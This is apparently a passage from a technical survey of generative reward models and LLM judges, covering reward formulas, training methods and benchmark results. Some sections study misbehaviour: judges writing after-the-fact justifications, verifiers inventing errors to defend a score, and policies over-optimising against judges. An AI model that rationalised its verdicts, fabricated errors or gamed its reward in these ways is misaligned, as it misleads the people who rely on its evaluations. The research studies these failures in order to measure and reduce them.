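A token's weight is 0.97 if the reference doubles its probability and 0.03 if the reference halves it. Training therefore mostly reinforces the parts of the evaluation that the reference supports. STEP-GRM needs neither the probe nor the reference criteria after training.

### A case with four criteria

The reinforcement learning uses GRPO, with this reward for each evaluation:

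reward = 1.0 × verdict + 1.0 × criteria + 0.2 × format.

The verdict term is 1 if the final choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. The criteria term is the share of criteria on which STEP-GRM and the probe agree. Guidance from reference criteria is a separate term in the loss, with a weight of 0.1.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter of under 100 words to a colleague whose father has died, and people prefer letter A. Four evaluations use the same four criteria, and all are correctly formatted. The probe's verdicts are in the second column.

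| Criterion | Probe | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 | Evaluation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | A | A | A | A | A |
| Warm in tone | Neutral | A | Neutral | A | Neutral |
| Mentions the father | B | A | B | B | B |
| Avoids giving advice | A | A | A | A | Neutral |
| **Final choice** | – | A | A | A | B |
| **Reward** | – | 1.70 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| **Advantage** | – | 0 | +1.07 | +0.53 | −1.60 |

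Evaluation 1 chooses the right letter but claims that it is better in every way. If only the verdict were rewarded, evaluations 1, 2 and 3 would all have an advantage of +0.58. Here evaluation 1 has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce it.

The reward adds its terms instead of multiplying them, so an evaluation with the wrong verdict can still get a positive reward. An evaluation that agrees with the probe on every criterion but makes the wrong final choice gets 1.2, the same as one that chooses correctly but agrees with the probe on nothing. The rewards used by Wang, Wang and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and colleagues give no credit for reasons when the verdict is wrong.

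### STEP-GRM's results

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the judge on validation pairs from HelpSteer3. They measured how often its final choice was right, how closely its criteria matched the reference criteria, and how often its verdicts on the matching criteria were right.

| Training | Final choice | Match with reference criteria | Verdicts on single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
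| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| STEP-GRM without reference criteria | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

Verdict-only training improved the final choices but worsened the reasoning behind them, as in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment. The full method improved all three measures. The probe accounts for most of the gain on single criteria, while the reference criteria mainly helped the judge choose what to examine. This is consistent with Maniparambil and colleagues' finding that a teacher that only scores tokens is poor at locating errors, even with a correct solution in its prompt.

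*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Its judge lists the differences between two answers before writing any criteria. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but reduced the share of the reference evidence it found from 68.3% to 54.1%. The two papers share a lead author and most of their data sources, so *RIGHTDIFF* isn't an independent replication. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues found the decline independently, so it is fairly well established for judges trained this way.

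The size of STEP-GRM's improvement is less certain, because part of it may come from learning how Qwen models organise an evaluation. Qwen3.5-Plus turned the annotators' feedback into the test's reference evaluations and also computed the scores for criteria. A related Qwen model wrote the training evaluations, and STEP-GRM itself started from Qwen3.

The probe may not be fully independent of an overall preference either. It learned from evaluations in which the large model wrote the criteria, the verdicts on them and the final choice together. If that model tended to favour its preferred answer on every criterion, the probe would have learned to do the same. RIGHTDIFF's training data is partly protected against this because the model that wrote the criteria saw only the request and a list of differences, not the answers, so it had less opportunity to write criteria that favoured the answer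 it preferred.

Checking the reasoning improved the final verdicts only modestly on standard benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3% over RewardBench and RM-Bench after verdict-only training and 79.7% with the full method. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model still led on RewardBench with 93.8%. ArmoRM, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.4%, and the larger STEP-GRM model scored 87.2%.

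STEP-GRM did much better than both on RM-Bench, with 75.7% against 67.3% and 67.7%. RM-Bench penalises judges that rely on style, so better reasoning should help there. But scalar models can also do well on it, since the best of NVIDIA's much larger ones scored 82.4%.

### Extending a small number of human critiques

Most preference datasets have no written explanations, so STEP-GRM's developers had a language model write the reference explanations. RM-NLHF (Wang, Wang and colleagues) and EnGRICH instead learn from the few human critiques available and apply what they learn to other pairs.

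In RM-NLHF, the reward for a correct verdict is 1, plus λ if the critique is sound. For pairs without a human critique, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the total reward from the request, the answers and the judge's critique. With λ = 1 and a correct verdict, a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

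MetaRM needs regular updates because the judge's critiques change during training. When MetaRM was kept fixed, its predictions became less accurate and the judge did worse. The judge did worse still when only pairs with human critiques could receive the bonus, performing below a judge trained on verdicts alone.

Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge averages 64.8% on seven benchmarks, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The gain over the same judge without the critique bonus is therefore 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

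Better evidence that the critiques themselves improved comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote programs using only a judge's critiques. With RM-NLHF's critiques, 87.2% of the programs were correct, compared with 82.3% with those of a verdict-only judge. This test doesn't depend on how closely the critiques resemble human ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number wastes most of what a human critique contains. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without. Their "MetaCritic" has two parts. A rubric generator lists the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover, and a verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, then

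score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose there are five key points and the critique covers three correctly. If it leaves out the other two, it scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it leaves out one and gets the other wrong, it scores 6/9 = 0.67. The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus a multiple of this score.

The list of key points also helps when all of the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right answer, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one in the group.

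For pairs without human critiques, the rubric generator learns from the verdicts. Critiques with right verdicts should score higher on its key points than critiques with wrong ones. The generator's reward for each such comparison is log σ(score of right − score of wrong), which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to critiques. If the scores are 0.75 and 0.40, the reward is −0.53, compared with −0.69 if they are equal. The generator could learn to list whatever predicts the verdict, including superficial features, but continued training on the pairs with human critiques should limit this.

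| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. In this comparison, run by EnGRICH's developers, RM-NLHF did no better overall than verdict-only training. EnGRICH's advantage depended on letting the rubric generator keep learning. When they froze the generator after its initial training, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, below the verdict-only result. Yet EnGRICH's verifier and STEP-GRM's probe both work well when frozen. Perhaps the narrow question of whether a critique covers a particular point changes less during training than the question of what it should cover.

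How well EnGRICH's critiques agree with people's depends heavily on the measure. By RM-NLHF's test, only 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without the reward for key points. The F1 score between the judge's critiques and the human ones also improved, from 15% to 19%, but was still low.

### Checking whether reported errors are real

In mathematics, a critique can be right or wrong regardless of what an annotator wrote. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs. Its verifier summarises the problems in a proof and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it justified that score with errors that don't exist, like the bugs that CriticGPT sometimes invented.

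DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", a second check of whether the errors reported in the verifier's analysis are real. DeepSeek says this greatly reduced invented errors. The proof generator also learns to find and fix problems in its own work before it finishes, so an invented error could lead it to change a sound argument.

Checking whether the reported errors are real is a better standard than comparing the critique with a human one, because a verifier can earn credit for a real error that no annotator noticed. But it doesn't reveal errors the verifier missed. It is also much harder to apply to a letter of condolence, because there may be no definite answer to whether a letter is too sombre, whereas a step either follows from the previous one or doesn't.

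### Whether the text caused the verdict

Even perfect agreement with human reasons wouldn't prove that the critique led to the verdict. A judge could choose the longer answer because of its length and then list the points a person would have made, and its reasoning would still be rated as sound under the measures used for RM-NLHF and STEP-GRM. A judge that followed its own reasoning to the verdict would score lower on these measures if that reasoning was unusual.

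Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a judge can learn to write humanlike reasons without using them to reach its verdicts. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing for after-the-fact justification by changing something that isn't evidence and seeing whether the judge's decision or explanation changes. For example, we could label one of the letters as the work of a famous author. If the judge now prefers that letter and praises its rhythm, the praise is probably a justification for a choice that the label caused. A judge that passes the test may still be influenced by cues that nobody tested.

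The paper's formal definition of a faithful explanation suits judges that decide first and explain afterwards. It requires that the explanation add no information about the decision beyond what the texts being judged already provide. A reward model that writes a critique first should fail this condition, because its critique is supposed to affect the verdict. GenRM, for instance, can give the same solution very different scores after different critiques.

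A more direct test is to edit the text. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) does this on a fact-checking task with masked diffusion models, which can fill in missing words in any order. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in place and let the model write the justification, the justification supported the right answer in 44% of cases. In most other cases it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%).

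The researchers then gave the model these bad justifications and had it fill in only the verdict. The verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. But when the model wrote freely, as it does in normal use, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps and filled in the justification afterwards.

This result may not apply to reward models that write from left to right and put the verdict last. They could still favour an answer before writing anything, then write criteria that support it. A comparable experiment on STEP-GRM would change its written verdicts on the criteria from A to B and let it finish. If it still chose A, it would have made its decision before writing the criteria, even if they closely matched the reasons people gave.

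## A test of whether better judges train better models

Most of the tests so far compare a judge's verdicts with existing labels, but the more accurate of two judges doesn't always train the better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing with judges that answer at once. It tested both kinds on fixed test pairs and also used them to train policies.

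### Stories, votes and a reference judge

The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The preferences came from Reddit, where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories to predict which story had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. This "gold" judge then replaced human readers, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. It labelled the pairs used to train smaller judges and later rated the policies' stories.

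The team trained two versions of the smaller judge at each size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The direct version outputs only "A" or "B" and was trained on the gold judge's labels by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning version writes out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained by GRPO, with a reward for each verdict that matched the label. The team also added a bonus for being right whichever story came first, but it had no real effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0.

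The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned from the judges through online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts conflicted, the team discarded the pair. Otherwise, the DPO loss made the preferred story more likely. Because the pairs came from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset, the judge had to compare text that changed during training.

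Every ten updates, the team sampled stories from the policy, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings. These ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, whereas training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised agreement only to 64.7%.

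In policy training the order was usually reversed. The direct judge's policy reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
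| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so the gold judge would prefer the direct judge's policy about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals only account for chance in the gold judge's comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result.

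In a separate set of ratings, for a policy and judge with 4 billion parameters each, the policy peaked at 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 over the next 140 updates, even though that judge rated it higher and higher. Such over-optimisation was more severe with reasoning judges overall. Across the eight settings, their policies lost an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for direct judges.

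Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with unfinished versions of the reasoning judge. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of GRPO and on 82.3% after 300. Training with the 250-step version produced the better policy, so choosing a judge by its accuracy would have led to a worse policy.

Making the judge larger helped a lot, even when it was already as large as the policy. With direct judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with a judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy did only slightly better, reaching 1,736 with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Enlarging the judge could be more economical than enlarging the policy, because the developer doesn't need the judge once training ends. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the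 largest.

### Why reasoning may not be to blame

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The direct judges learned by fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so either difference could explain the results.

The gold judge is a bigger problem. It is a Qwen3 model that, like the direct judges, answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuned judges read unfamiliar stories, they may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. If so, the direct judges may have done well partly because those preferences match the gold judge's, though the team didn't test this.

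A different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the stories each policy wrote at its peak. It picked the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, barely more than half. The count was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones. No people compared the stories.

A highly rated policy could also write repetitively. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a direct judge of the same size opened 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. A judge that is shown only two stories for one prompt can't detect that the policy begins nearly every story that way.

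The experiment is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy, but much weaker evidence that written reasoning does harm. It didn't include a scalar reward model, so it doesn't show whether either kind of judge is better than a Bradley-Terry model.

Accuracy can mislead partly because some mistakes do more damage than others. In online DPO, a wrong verdict pushes the policy toward the worse response, and the size and direction of the push depend on the pair. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but a judge that always favors the same dramatic opening keeps pushing the policy the same way, even if its overall error rate is lower.

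### Scores too close together to teach

When a policy learns from scores instead of verdicts, the gaps between the scores matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and two reward models score them:

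| Answer | True quality | Model 1's score | Model 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while model 2 puts B and C in the wrong order. Basic reinforcement learning pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its score minus the average score. For A, B and C, the pushes are +0.01, 0 and −0.01 with model 1, and +0.5, −0.5 and 0 with model 2. Multiplying each push by the answer's true quality minus the average quality, then adding the results, shows how fast true quality rises at first. The totals are 0.01 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2, so true quality initially rises 25 times as fast with model 2, even though it is less accurate.

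Multiplying model 1's scores by 50 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. What remains is a model that uses up its range on answers the policy hardly ever writes. It might score gibberish at −1 and every competent letter of condolence at about 0.5. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

variance = average of (score − average score)²,

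where both averages are over the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times variance^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

The experiments testing the theory used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of ArmoRM, a scalar model, as the true reward. One reward model was perfectly accurate because it ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the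 data, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one designed to make training slow, so they are more useful as an illustration of the theory than as an estimate of the effect's size.

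Accuracy still matters, especially in long training runs. Policies trained with the ordinary reward models levelled off sooner than those trained with the true reward, and could get worse with further training. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that selects good responses won't necessarily train a good policy.

The best reward model for training also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly the same score to all of another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied by policy, so a single leaderboard can't show which one to use for each policy.

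GRPO rescales the scores in each group. It would turn model 1's scores into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, which removes the slowdown, but it would enlarge random differences between equally good answers just as much. The theorem covers training without this rescaling, and it also can't explain Raychev and colleagues' results, because online DPO uses only the judge's verdicts.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

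Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, made the comparison with scalar models that Raychev and colleagues left out. The team, which includes developers of GRAM, started from the same Llama models and trained scalar and generative versions on HelpSteer3's preferences. The generative versions also learned from the annotators' explanations. They ranked answers clearly better than the scalar versions on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

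The team then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. GRPO needs a number for each answer, so the generative model compared each answer with the policy's most probable one. The reward was the probability that the generative model gave to the verdict "this answer is better".

The first three columns below are chat benchmarks scored by language models, and the last is a set of 500 MATH problems. The reward models in this table have 8 billion parameters.

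| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard 2 | WildBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative model, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative model, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, wins against fixed answers | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

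With probabilities as rewards, the generative model's advantage largely disappeared. It was slightly ahead of the scalar model on two benchmarks and slightly behind on the other two. Written reasoning didn't help overall either. A version that gave its verdict without it scored a little lower on AlpacaEval 2 but higher on the other three benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's probabilities. Once a judge has written that answer A is better, its probability of naming A is close to 1, whether A is slightly or far better. They checked this with a generative model that grades one answer at a time and found that 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

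Suppose four answers, from best to worst, get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. Their GRPO advantages are +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but hardly learns to prefer the best to the third best.

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of sampled answers, and an answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. The four answers would have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

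The judge's verdicts can form a cycle. To resolve it, the team can have the judge compare each pair eight times and settle the clearest pairs first. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so the policy would learn nothing. RRC accepts the first two results and overrides the third, which gives the order A, B, C. Leaving out this correction lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger.

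The other version compares each answer with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, from a reference policy and counts how many anchors it beats. With eight votes per comparison, this version reached 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2, the best result of any method.

Anchors may work better because they preserve more information about the gaps between answers. If eight sampled answers are compared with each other and have a consistent order, their wins are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, even when the best two are almost identical. Those two would usually beat about the same number of anchors, so their rewards would be close.

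The paper also presents anchors as the faster method, with 10.6 hours of training against 13.2 when answers are compared with one another. But comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as answers.

Extra computing doesn't fully explain the improvement. A policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge that averaged probabilities over the same number of judgements scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 36 for both versions of RRC. The gains on MATH are also reassuring, because a program can check those answers.

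However, the team didn't try rewarding the policy by rank with the scalar model. Its scores already put the eight answers in order, so this would have taken almost no extra computation. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the generative judge and how much from replacing scores with ranks.

*CE-RM* (2026) describes a different remedy, a 4-billion-parameter judge that first writes criteria based on the question alone, then uses them to score each answer separately. The paper reports that this judge improved policies more in reinforcement learning than other generative reward models did, including much larger ones that compare answers in pairs.

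### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

These written judgements take a lot of computing, which already made GenRM hard to justify over majority voting on a small compute budget. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that gives a quick verdict on two answers and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low.

The model gives its quick verdict as its first token, "A" or "B", and learns it with a Bradley-Terry loss on the two tokens' probabilities. GRPO then trains the written reasoning. To switch from the quick verdict to written reasoning, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, so the model can reuse nearly all the computation it did to read the answers.

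The system reasons before giving a verdict only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", which has a threshold of 0.642 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The second is how little probability the model gives to other tokens, since uncertainty tends to spread some probability over irrelevant words. If "A" and "B" had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, the gap would be 0.82 and the model would give its verdict without reasoning. With 0.60 and 0.35, the gap is only 0.25, so the model would reason first if the second measure was also below its threshold.

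| Model with 8 billion parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdicts only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Reasoning only when unsure was as accurate as always reasoning and used 22.5% fewer tokens on average. The saving was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench.

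The scalar Skywork model scored only 1.1 points lower on average, even though it writes no reasoning. Both models started from Qwen3, but Wu and colleagues report that Skywork was trained on 20 million annotations and theirs on 20,000 examples. This suggests that reasoning can make up for having much less preference data, though a developer who has the data may not need the reasoning.

On JudgeBench's 700 test cases, reasoning corrected 180 wrong quick verdicts but also reversed 127 right ones. Always choosing the better of the quick and reasoned verdicts would have scored 90.3%. The model settled 39% of all test cases, 5,687 in total, without reasoning. It got 214 of them wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors. The model would gain more from recognising when a doubtful quick verdict is already right than from reasoning about these cases too.

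Wu and colleagues tested the model only on benchmarks and didn't train a policy with it. The savings might be smaller in training, because two answers from the same policy are often similar in quality, which would make the quick verdict uncertain more often.
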